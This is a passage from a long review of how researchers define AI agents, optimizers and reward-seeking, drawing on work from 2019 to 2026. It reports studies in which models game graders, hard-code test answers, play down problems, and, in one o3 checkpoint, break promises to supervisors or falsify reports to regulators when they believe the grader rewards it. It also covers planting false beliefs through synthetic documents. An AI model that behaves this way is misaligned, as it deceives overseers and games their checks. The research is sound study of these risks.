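where $p$ is the starting distribution and $g$ is the agent's value function. At $k=0$ nothing changes. As $k$ grows without limit, all the probability goes to the states that the agent values most, so this optimizer turns into a maximizer only at the extreme.

In one example, an agent controls two railway switches. Each of two trains can go straight or turn, and if both turn, they crash.

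| Result | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four states. If all four are equally likely at first, the average human value is 0.5. With the formula above, this average falls to about 0.26 at $k=10$ and 0.006 at $k=50$, because a crash becomes almost certain.

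Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state as perfect, disagreement about a single state is enough to allow a catastrophe of this kind, however many states there are. If people regard some states as perfect, a catastrophe requires more disagreement. With 100 states, nine of them perfect, a catastrophic value function has to disagree with the human one about at least ten states.

The theorem shows that a catastrophic value function *can* pass the researchers' test, not that training is likely to produce one. It also requires the disagreement to be about a state that the agent then ranks at the very top. Shah's example of a stubbed toe is also a single disagreement, but a harmless one. The model also gives the agent a value function over states of the world, which Shah said nobody was entitled to assume about AI in general. Cross and colleagues do depart from the older picture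 in their practical advice, which recommends designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, over relying only on training before release.

Levine, also writing in 2026, still introduces the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem as "the classical coherence theorem", three years after Thornley asked people in AI safety to stop suggesting that such theorems exist. But he presents the utility maximizer as only one of two models of an agent. The other, from neuroscience, is an "active predictor", whose goal is a probability distribution over what it would like to observe. For example, an agent that strongly expects a body temperature of 37°C is surprised by the cold and puts on a coat.

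The two models overlap. If the goal distribution gives warmth a probability of 0.9 and cold 0.1, the surprise, measured as minus the natural logarithm of the probability, is 0.11 for warmth and 2.30 for cold. Choosing actions to minimize expected surprise is the same as maximizing expected utility, with the logarithm of each probability as the utility. But the active predictor also values information for its own sake. It may look behind a door even if nothing it could find there would change what it does next, while an expected-utility maximizer would place no value on that information.

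## What training produces: rewards, policies and learned search, 2019 to 2026

Many of the newer arguments for AI risk depend on what a neural network learns in training. Reinforcement learning changes a network so that it gets more reward. In a 2019 essay, "Utility ≠ Reward", Vladimir Mikulik, one of Hubinger's co-authors, argued that the trained network isn't necessarily *trying* to get reward.

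### Optimized and optimizing

Evolution optimized humans for having descendants, but Mikulik pointed out that sperm and egg donation would be far more popular if people cared about having descendants for its own sake. Likewise, a network that training has optimized for reward may be optimizing for something else, or not optimizing for anything. Mikulik called the network's own objective its "utility", but he used the word loosely and did not claim that trained networks maximize expected utility.

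Mikulik's main argument was that reward can't be a policy's objective, because a policy can't pursue something it has no access to. A policy normally picks its action without receiving any reward as input. The training algorithm uses the reward afterwards to adjust the policy.

That conclusion is too strong, because a policy that can predict which actions bring reward could pursue reward without ever observing it. People similarly work to be remembered after they die, though they will never see whether they are. One commenter expected that if trainers did show a policy its reward, the policy would make better choices but also be more likely to tamper with the reward.

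The title caused confusion too, because another commenter already used "utility maximizer" for an agent with a goal of its own and "reward maximizer" for an agent that follows an outside signal, and at first thought the essay was about those two. More than a year after the essay, Mikulik wrote that a more important term, "mesa-optimisation", had been a mistake and that he would now choose something like "learned goal-directedness". The worry was that training might produce systems with the wrong goals, whether or not they pursued those goals by internal search.

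### Reward as a way of changing the network

Alex Turner's earlier theorems about power had treated reward as the agent's goal. In "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), he argued that networks trained by reinforcement learning will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. He thought reward was better understood as shaping a network's habits of thought.

The simplest reinforcement learning update shows what he meant:

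$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the reward that followed, and $\alpha$ is a step size. Suppose a cleaning robot is equally likely to pick up a piece of rubbish or ignore it, its policy has a single weight, and $\alpha$ is 0.4. If it picks up the rubbish and the reward is 1, the update raises the probability of doing so again from 50% to 55%. A reward of 2 would raise it to 60%, and a reward of 0 would leave it unchanged. The reward sets the size of the change, but the formula does not make reward the robot's goal.

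After many such updates the robot may have a rule such as "if there is rubbish in the middle of the camera image, pick it up". Turner expected training to produce many such rules, each active in certain situations. If the robot later became clever enough to understand that pressing a button would give it unlimited reward, it still might not press the button, because its habits would be to pick up rubbish and it might foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead.

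This argument applies to policies that training adjusts directly. If a system instead has one part that predicts reward and another that searches for the plan with the highest prediction, the argument doesn't apply, because predicted reward is the search objective. Turner accepted that someone could build a reward maximizer but denied that reinforcement learning produces one by default.

Richard Ngo thought Turner's claim was overstated. In "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" (2022), Ngo and two co-authors explained how a policy could develop goals about the feedback process itself. A robot that trains only on rubbish can do well with habits about rubbish, but the thousands of tasks a language model trains on have little in common except that something grades the result. Concepts related to the grading could therefore be useful on all of them, and training might turn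 those concepts into goals. Turner's formula permits this, because reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, including one about what the grader will accept. So the disagreement was about which computations training would actually strengthen, and in 2022 there was little evidence either way.

### "Agent" as a label for policies

In *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* (2023), Turner compared researchers who call every trained policy an "agent" to a detective who calls one of the suspects "criminal". He preferred "policy" until someone knew how the network makes its choices. If the network turned out to plan towards an internally represented goal, he was willing to call that computation agentic.

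Turner wrote that throughout his doctorate he had accepted that reinforcement learning creates agents and that other kinds of training don't. He later asked why one way of computing weight updates should produce planning when another, such as learning to predict web pages, should not. He suspected that people were mainly relying on the word "agent". Researchers had used it for policies since at least 1995, when the first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook came out, and they had not chosen it after studying which algorithms produce planning.

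Turner then looked for better reasons to think that reinforcement learning produces agents. Engineers use it for games and robots, which seem to call for autonomous action. A policy's present behaviour affects the data it later trains on, which might favour policies that look further ahead. Human brains seem to learn partly through something like reinforcement learning, and humans sometimes plan. Turner considered the first two reasons weak, but he still leaned towards the view that reinforcement learning combines abilities a network already has and directs them towards goals. He also warned that a network trained only to predict text could seek power, whatever people called it.

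Commenters offered a reason, independent of the name, why reinforcement learning makes goals more likely, though not guaranteed. Training on prediction grades a network on every word, which leaves it little freedom, whereas reinforcement learning may grade only the result. A chess policy that gets one reward at the end of a 40-move game has to find 40 useful moves by itself, and representing intermediate aims, such as control of the centre, would help it find them.

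Others found "policy" awkward. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, has a "policy network" that suggests moves and a tree search that examines them, so it is unclear whether "the policy" includes the search. Several agents in a simulation can also share one policy, in which case "policy" can't replace "agent". Another commenter considered it a category mistake to call a policy an agent, because a policy is a function, like source code in a file, and only a running system connected to sensors and actuators could be an agent.

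One commenter would rather keep the familiar word "agent" and add, when necessary, that an RL agent may be only a set of reactions to situations. That works among specialists, but Turner's own experience suggests that they forget the warning.

### Can an argument survive a change of words?

Turner widened his complaint in *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), which lists terms that he thought implied more than had been shown, including "reward", "utility", "power-seeking", "optimization pressure" and "optimization daemon". He borrowed the idea from a 1976 memo in which the AI researcher Drew McDermott mocked programmers for naming a program's main loop UNDERSTAND. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead, to see whether anyone still believed that it understood something.

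Turner also said that much of the case for expecting AI accidents comes down to "a set of subtle word games". Several commenters agreed that the names mislead people but rejected this claim. They discussed the researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2022 argument that the easiest ways to train powerful AI would probably lead to a takeover. One commenter thought that she could replace "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" and lose nothing. Turner disagreed because he thought that, without the word, it was harder to justify singling out reward from all the long-term goals a trained AI might have.

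Substituting words in this way is a good test of an argument. One argument is that an agent maximizes reward, so it will seize control of the reward button. In neutral words, the premise is that training strengthened whatever computations came before reinforcement, and it no longer follows that the policy will seize control of the button. Another argument is that if a policy makes long-term plans and predicts that people will interfere with them, it has a reason to stop those people. This argument uses none of the disputed words, and its weak point is the assumption that a policy will plan and predict in this way, which researchers can investigate.

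Some commenters thought people should correct bad arguments rather than police language. One used "expectation" to mean a weighted average and did not want to add a disclaimer every time. Turner answered that he usually objected only when he saw a mistake in the reasoning, and estimated that he had lost about 3,000 hours of work because of such words. Another commenter wanted people to stop saying "optimize", because they can use it to avoid explaining what the feedback loop is, when it operates and what else it changes.

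### Searching now or replaying past searches

In 2022, the AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguished two kinds of optimizer by how they arrive at their output. A *direct* optimizer searches for a good answer each time it is given a problem, while an *amortised* optimizer has learned from many solved problems and produces an answer straight away. The term comes from accounting, where companies spread the cost of a purchase over many years. Similarly, most of the computation for an amortised optimizer happens during training, and each later answer takes little.

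A route planner that examines the map is a direct optimizer. A network could instead learn from a million finished routes and name the next turn without comparing alternatives. Both may normally send a driver from Lyon to Turin through the Fréjus tunnel. If the tunnel closes and the map shows the closure, the route planner finds another way. The network will do so only if it learned something from its training data that applies to closed roads.

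With more computing time, a direct optimizer can examine more options and so can keep improving its answers, while an amortised optimizer of this simple kind gives the same answer however long it has. The quality of its answer depends on its training data and how well it generalizes from that data.

Millidge thought that the older literature on AI risk was mostly about direct optimizers, while large language models were mostly amortised. An amortised policy can still be very competent and can steer its surroundings, as Skalse's simple game-player does. But it is less likely to produce an extreme plan unlike anything in its training.

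Many systems combine direct and amortised optimization. AlphaZero's tree search is direct optimization, and its policy network learns to predict the results of the search. Language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer also do some direct search, even if each word comes from an amortised process. A network could also learn to search internally, and Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a mesa-optimizer. Researchers had to look inside trained networks to find out whether this happens.

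### Gradient descent inside a transformer

A language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, although its weights stay the same. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues offered an explanation in "Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent" (2023). Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use attention layers to combine information from different positions in the input. Von Oswald's team showed that a simplified attention layer can do the same calculation as one step of gradient descent.

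Say the prompt contains two examples, in which an input of 1 goes with 2 and an input of 2 goes with 4, and the network has to predict what goes with 3. One method is to fit a rule of the form $y = wx$ by gradient descent, starting from $w = 0$. With the loss

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(wx_i - y_i)^2,$$

the slope at zero is −(1×2 + 2×4)/2 = −5. A step size of 0.4 moves $w$ to 2, so the prediction for 3 is 6.

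The attention layer makes its prediction without calculating $w$. It multiplies the new input by each example input, which gives 3 and 6, and uses these results to weight the example answers. The weighted sum is 3×2 + 6×4 = 30, and multiplying it by 0.4/2 gives 6 again. The two procedures always give the same result because they add the same terms in a different order.

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained small transformers on randomly generated problems of this type. In some cases training found the same weights they had worked out by hand, and in others the trained network made almost the same predictions as gradient descent. They described these networks as mesa-optimizers.

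These networks are optimizers in the search sense, because the calculation improves a candidate rule according to a measure of error. But a single step compares very little, so it is about as doubtful a case of search as an agent picking the highest score from a table. The experiments don't support calling the networks optimizers in the steering sense, because the objective is to fit the examples in the prompt and the network can affect only its prediction. It is also uncertain how far the result applies to real language models, since Lingfeng Shen and colleagues found that the two kinds of learning behaved differently in LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta.

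### Look-ahead in a chess network

In "Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for planning in a network trained for practical use, the one in the strong chess program Leela Chess Zero. The program combines its network with a tree search. They removed the search and studied the network alone, which picks a move in a single pass. They used puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not, since simple rules of thumb might be enough for easier puzzles.

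They had three kinds of evidence:

- They replaced the network's internal activity on one square at a time with activity from a slightly different position. Changing the square where the player's *next* move would end often did unusual damage to the choice of the *current* move.
- They found components that carry information between the squares of later moves and those of earlier ones.
- They trained a simple classifier to read the player's next move, two turns ahead, from the network's internal activity. It was right 92% of the time, in positions with a single best line of play.

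A classifier can find information that a network never uses, so the replacement test matters most. With it, Jenner and colleagues showed that the network relies on the information when it chooses a move.

A full search compares several sequences of moves, whereas looking ahead can mean following only one. Jenner and colleagues claimed only that the network looks ahead. In 2025 Diogo Cruz reported that the same network can process information up to seven moves ahead in some positions and that it processes more than one sequence of moves, which is closer to the search sense of "optimizer". The behaviour varied a lot from position to position, so the network probably combines some look-ahead with many learned patterns.

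### Plans in Sokoban

In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train a network to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make the level impossible to solve. The researchers did not give the network a planner or a model of the game, but it solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move, as one would expect of a direct optimizer.

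Thomas Bush and colleagues examined a network of this kind in "Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning" (2025). It has three layers and runs through them three times for every move. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activity, the direction from which the player would next step onto each square of the 8-by-8 board and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, these predictions form a map of what the network is going to do. The map became more accurate when the network had more time.

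In levels with a short route and a long one, Bush and colleagues then altered the network's internal activity so that it represented the long route. The player usually took that route, so the plan affects what the network does. The researchers also found that the way plans develop looks like a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at once. The network's ability to use extra time appeared at about the same stage of training as these plans.

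Later that year, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues described much of the mechanism in a network with 1.29 million weights. Some parts of the network extend a path square by square. The strength of the activity along a path works like a score, and when two paths compete, the network keeps the stronger one. If a path runs into a wall, its activity weakens and the network backtracks.

This is the best evidence so far for a learned optimizer in the search sense. The network generates options, scores them and keeps the better ones. It also steers the boxes towards their targets, so it is an optimizer in the steering sense as long as the level is still solvable. It does not quite match Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective. Taufeeque and colleagues found separate scores for separate boxes and layers, but no single measure of how good the whole position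 is. The network's plans concern only boxes and walls, so it has no reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

### Selection without a coherent goal

By 2025, researchers had found search in some small networks but still lacked a good way to describe any motives large language models might have. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed one in "The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations". Their basic unit is the *cognitive pattern*, a computation inside the AI that influences its actions. Turner's rule for picking up rubbish is one example.

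According to the model, a pattern's influence depends on selection and on how likely the pattern was to arise in the first place. Selection means that a pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that makes training strengthen it. A well-known video game experiment shows why both matter. Researchers trained a policy by rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. "Go to the coin" and "run right" earned the same reward, so selection did not favour either. When the researchers moved the coin, the policy ran right and ignored it.

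A third pattern, "find out what earns reward and do that", would have scored just as well, provided the network could carry it out. Mallen and Shlegeris call an AI dominated by such a pattern a reward-seeker. Here "seeker" summarizes how the AI's behaviour depends on circumstances. It does not imply that the network contains a component that stores the goal, though the word sounds like another term for an agent with a goal. They also allowed for a "kludge", a mixture of many patterns that together earn high reward although none of them aims at it. A good kludge and a reward-seeker look the same to an observer during training.

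"Fitness-seeking" is the wider term for a family of motives, including reward-seeking, that centre on doing well in training or evaluation. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the reasons to expect reward-seekers apply to the whole family. Each of these motives is a simple goal that leads directly to high scores. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misbehaviour, such as writing the expected test answers into a program or playing down problems, as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking.

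Jan Betley, another safety researcher, recommended the vocabulary more generally in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026). He thought the usual terms for language models were probably holding research back, and that better ones would match how training works. Turner had asked for much the same in 2023. "Cognitive pattern" goes further than "policy" did because it gives researchers something to look for inside the network.

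### Setting the grader against the developers

A model that does what its developers want and a reward-seeker behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, gave models false beliefs that the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

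They defined reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards, and they held that this degree can differ between coding tasks and ordinary chat. Citing Turner, they noted that a model can reliably earn high reward without thinking about reward at all, and they did not count this as reward-seeking.

To plant the beliefs, they trained models on invented documents such as news articles, style guides and transcripts of meetings. One set of about 4,600 documents might imply that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards a compact way of writing lists in Python, called a comprehension. Another might imply that users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy of the model read documents with the two preferences reversed. The measure was

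$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f) - R(\text{grader opposes } f),$$

where $R$ is how often the model's code has feature $f$, and the other party always wants the opposite of what the grader wants. If 80% of programs contain comprehensions in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour.

Planting only a belief about the grader would not have worked. A model that learned that the grader likes comprehensions might have used more of them because it inferred that users like them too. In early trials, models made inferences of this sort.

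Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models that they had trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attributed to weak training of that model.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When two of those three were set against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. The trend was clear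 on some sets of tasks and mixed on others.

In one test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish the job without it. Some documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the job and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while others implied that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the job finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
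|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model can falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern. In some transcripts, the late model wrote that leadership wanted honesty but that the work would probably be graded on whether the tests passed, and then broke its promise.

### How much of Turner's claim is left?

These results count against the strong reading of Turner's claim, that reward never becomes anything like a goal. By the end of that run, the model's beliefs about the grader had a large effect on what it did. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same team, includes a case that is hard to explain any other way. When a user asked for a random odd number and some stray text suggested that a grader would reward even ones, the model answered 4.

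Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from inside other models. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit for reward. When researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward in training fell, so the model had been using that representation to earn reward.

Turner's more careful claim, that networks won't value reward *primarily and for its own sake*, is still open, because Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both a model that cares about the grader's approval itself and one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, such as avoiding changes to its weights. Turner's description of what reward does also fits the results. Nobody gave o3 the goal of pleasing a grader, but if the interpretation is right, thoughts about the grader often came before high rewards,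 and training made them more influential.

The late checkpoint is not a reward maximizer either, at least by this measure. A perfect reward maximizer with firm beliefs would have had a gap of 100 points. The late checkpoint's gap was 78 points on that task and smaller on others, although in some tests the models did not always recall what the documents had taught them.

Reward-seeking does not always look like cheating, either. Alexander Meinke, one of the authors, distinguished it from *reward-hacking* in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), after too many conversations in which people had confused the two. In a famous example of reward-hacking, an AI playing a boat-racing game circled to collect points and never finished the race. It had no concept of a grader, so it was not reward-seeking. A reward-seeker, by contrast, might decline to cheat on a programming test because it expects the grader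 to notice. It behaves as its developers intended, but would stop if it thought nobody was checking.

The two do tend to go together. Højmark and colleagues found an average gap in the grader's favour of 33 points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and 86 points for a version that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

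Researchers do not yet know how general the trend is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (4 December 2026), a researcher who posts as vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for this to refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning won't make every model a reward-seeker.

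### Why some traits spread

If training sometimes produces reward-seeking and sometimes doesn't, the useful question is what makes the difference. Several papers in late 2026 approached it with ideas from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe how the frequency of genes changes. In its simplest form, for traits that copies inherit exactly, it is

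$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w},$$

where $z$ is a trait, $w$ is how strongly selection favours whatever carries it, and a bar means an average.

Suppose a model mentions the grader in 10% of its answers. Those answers earn an average reward of 0.8, and the others earn 0.5. If training makes each answer more or less common in proportion to its reward, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.027 and the average reward is 0.53. The share of answers that mention the grader therefore rises by 0.027/0.53, or about 5 percentage points, to 15%. The trait can spread this way without causing the higher reward, for example if the model happens to mention the grader mostly in its more careful answers and the care is what earns the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* uses the equation to track such "hitchhiker" traits, which the reward does not target.

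On 3 December, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It introduces a broader framework, "Trait Selection Decomposition", for measuring the different pressures that make a trait more common in training. They wanted researchers to be able to use these measurements to compare and test the qualitative arguments that dominated the subject, and they checked the framework on several training set-ups. It predicts that if computing power stays fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

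*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which even a very rare habit of thinking about reward comes to dominate if training is varied enough. For example, if 10,000 practice runs are spread evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them has up to 1,000 runs in which training can strengthen it. With 1,000 environments, that falls to 10. Thinking about what the grader wants can help in all 10,000 runs in either case.

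Hubinger and colleagues used almost the same reasoning in 2019 to argue that varied environments favour a network that searches. The newer argument requires only that a trait sometimes appears and tends to come with higher reward. The network doesn't need to search, store an objective or have coherent preferences. This makes the newer argument much easier to test, because researchers can count how often a trait appears at each checkpoint.

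Varied training should also spread good habits such as checking one's own code for mistakes, because checking helps in nearly every programming environment. Whether checking or the habit of pleasing the grader spreads faster depends on how common each was at the start and how often the grader rewards work that only looks correct.

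## The word "agent" becomes a product name and a measured property, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Turner asked researchers not to call a trained policy an "agent" until they knew how it made its choices. Around the same time, companies began to use the word for a product. In this newest sense, an agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with access to tools, until a task is done.

### A model in a loop

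Suppose a user wants an agent to fix a bug. An ordinary program sends the model the request and a list of tools, such as one that opens a file and one that runs the tests. The model replies with text, which may include a request to use a tool. If it does, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far, and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model's reply contains no tool request, or when it reaches a limit on steps or cost. The model's weights stay the same throughout, so any information the system needs later has to be in the text or in files it can reopen.

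Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe such systems as a new class of agents. They mention that the software company Salesforce aimed to deploy a billion agents by the end of 2025, and that Anthropic had enabled its Claude 3.5 model to look at screenshots, move a cursor and click.

They also compare seven definitions of "agent", from Russell and Norvig's in 1995 to one in a 2023 OpenAI paper by Yonadav Shavit and colleagues. The OpenAI paper describes agentic systems as taking actions that "consistently contribute towards achieving goals over an extended period of time", without anyone having specified their behaviour in advance. Anthropic's 2024 guide "Building Effective Agents" distinguishes agents from "workflows". A programmer fixes the steps of a workflow beforehand, while in an agent the model chooses the next step. OpenAI's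 "A Practical Guide to Building Agents" (2025) emphasizes that agents carry out tasks for a user independently.

These definitions are much narrower than the textbook one, which includes thermostats. They also differ from the usual sense in reinforcement learning, because the system need not learn anything or receive any reward while it works. They are closest to the everyday sense of someone who acts for a client, such as a travel agent. Risk writers, by contrast, usually meant a system with goals it would pursue even against its makers' wishes. A company can check that its product is an agent by watching it finish tasks, without finding out whether the network has such goals.

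As a product name, "agent" also now refers to a different part of the system: the network, which in Turner's terms is the policy, plus the loop and the tools. The same network can therefore run as a chatbot for one customer and as an agent for another.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to build two towers of roughly equal height from five blocks. The model could measure and move the blocks by typing commands, and a program returned the results, so the model was an agent in the product sense. The measurements were noisy, with a typical error of 10% of a block's height. The model measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Four of the five readings were between 9.65 and 11.32 cm, too close to rank the blocks reliably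 when a reading could easily be off by a centimetre. Averaging four measurements of each block would have halved the typical error.

The model built worse towers than it could have, and it is hard to say what it was pursuing. Its own text shows that it had understood the task and what would help. Developers may also have trained it to keep its output short, so it could have been trading accuracy for speed. Or it may have simply produced the kind of text that usually comes next in such a task, without pursuing anything. The loop works the same way whichever of these explanations is right.

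### Agency by degrees

*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of such products, notes that "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition. It relies instead on four properties from Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, who treated agency as a matter of degree:

- Underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
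- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or involve predictions about the distant future.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, chooses the papers, reads them and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic. It scores higher on underspecification and probably on planning, but its impact is still indirect if it only produces a document for someone to read.

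Ngo's six traits from 2020 were largely about what a system understands and how it plans, while Chan and colleagues' list is more about what people leave to the system. The newer list is easier to apply from outside, and the words "as if" in its third property mean that the system need not contain a goal. Chan and colleagues wanted to draw attention to harms that developers do not fully control, and they insisted that calling a system agentic does not relieve its developers of responsibility.

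Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also chose four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. At level 0 the system does only what the person in charge dictates, and at level 5 it does everything without oversight.
- Efficacy combines how much the system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. A system with limited powers in the physical world gets a 3, the same as one with complete control over a simulation.
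- Goal complexity runs from pursuing one simple goal directly, through juggling many subgoals, to generating new goals without limit.
- Generality runs from a single task, such as one game, to everything that human minds can do.

They then rated four systems.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
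| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo searches for the moves most likely to win, so it is the closest of the four to the maximizer of the older literature. But it scores lowest on every dimension except autonomy. It scores below a chatbot that only answers questions on goal complexity, because this dimension measures how complicated a goal a system can handle, not how persistently it pursues one. A car that stops when its passenger asks would get the same ratings as one that locks the doors to complete the trip.

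That gap is serious for anyone worried about systems that resist people, but less so for Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who wanted to help regulators decide how much oversight a system needs. They point out that the same model can have very different ratings depending on its tools and where people use it, so on their account agency is partly a property of the deployment.

The word "autonomy" is also ambiguous. Chan and colleagues quote a definition of it as operating for a long time without a human operator. Many factory robots are highly autonomous by that definition, but Chan and colleagues deny that they have agency, because their actions affect only the product they are making. *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, a 2026 review that lists agentic features drawn from 21 scholarly works, cites Russell and Norvig's idea that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge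 instead of its own experience. A robot that repeats one fixed program all night is autonomous by the first definition but not the second.

### Measuring the pursuit of a goal

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the property that these ratings leave out. They started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. They measured how well a utility function predicts a system's choices, so their work is relevant to "agent" and also to "maximizer" in the as-if sense.

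For a single decision, the method has three steps. The researcher chooses a utility function $U$, then assumes that the system picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, where a larger $\beta$ means that it pursues $U$ more reliably. Finally, the researcher finds the $\beta$ that predicts the system's actual behaviour best and compares that prediction with a random guess among the $n$ possible actions:

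$$\text{goal-directedness} = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n}\right].$$

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69. In base-2 logarithms that is 1 bit, the same as Yudkowsky's 2008 measure gives for hitting the better of two outcomes. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the utility function predicts its behaviour equally well with the sign reversed.

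The paper also reports tests of policies in a small grid world where the task is to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. Policies scored lower the more often they acted randomly. Perfect policies also scored lower when the goal was larger, since reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

If the utility function may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, which is Roko's old problem again. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes, which is its own output, would therefore reveal very little. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the researcher restrict utility to other things, such as where the cheese ends up. But a researcher who doesn't think of the right target can get a misleadingly low score. The method also requires running many policies in the system's environment,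 which may be impractical outside small test worlds.

Everitt and colleagues' measure is easier to apply to language models. It bears on "agent", since it concerns how fully a system uses its abilities for a goal that someone has given it:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{random result}}.$$

A model scores 0.75 if it builds a 17 cm tower when random stacking would give 14 cm and full use of its abilities would give 18 cm. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it makes full use of its abilities. To estimate what a model could do, the researchers tested it separately on each part of the task, such as measuring one block, and used simulations to combine the results.

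Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were among those that came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it use its abilities fully.

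Everitt and colleagues note that their measure covers only the goal in the prompt. A model with a strong goal of its own could score low because it neglects the tower task, so a low score is not evidence of safety. The models they tested are also old by now. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a 2026 study, also examines the network's internals, using classifiers that try to read its beliefs about its surroundings and its plans for several steps ahead. It does this partly because behaviour alone may not show whether a system lacks a goal or just the ability to reach it.

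### Utility functions fitted to answers

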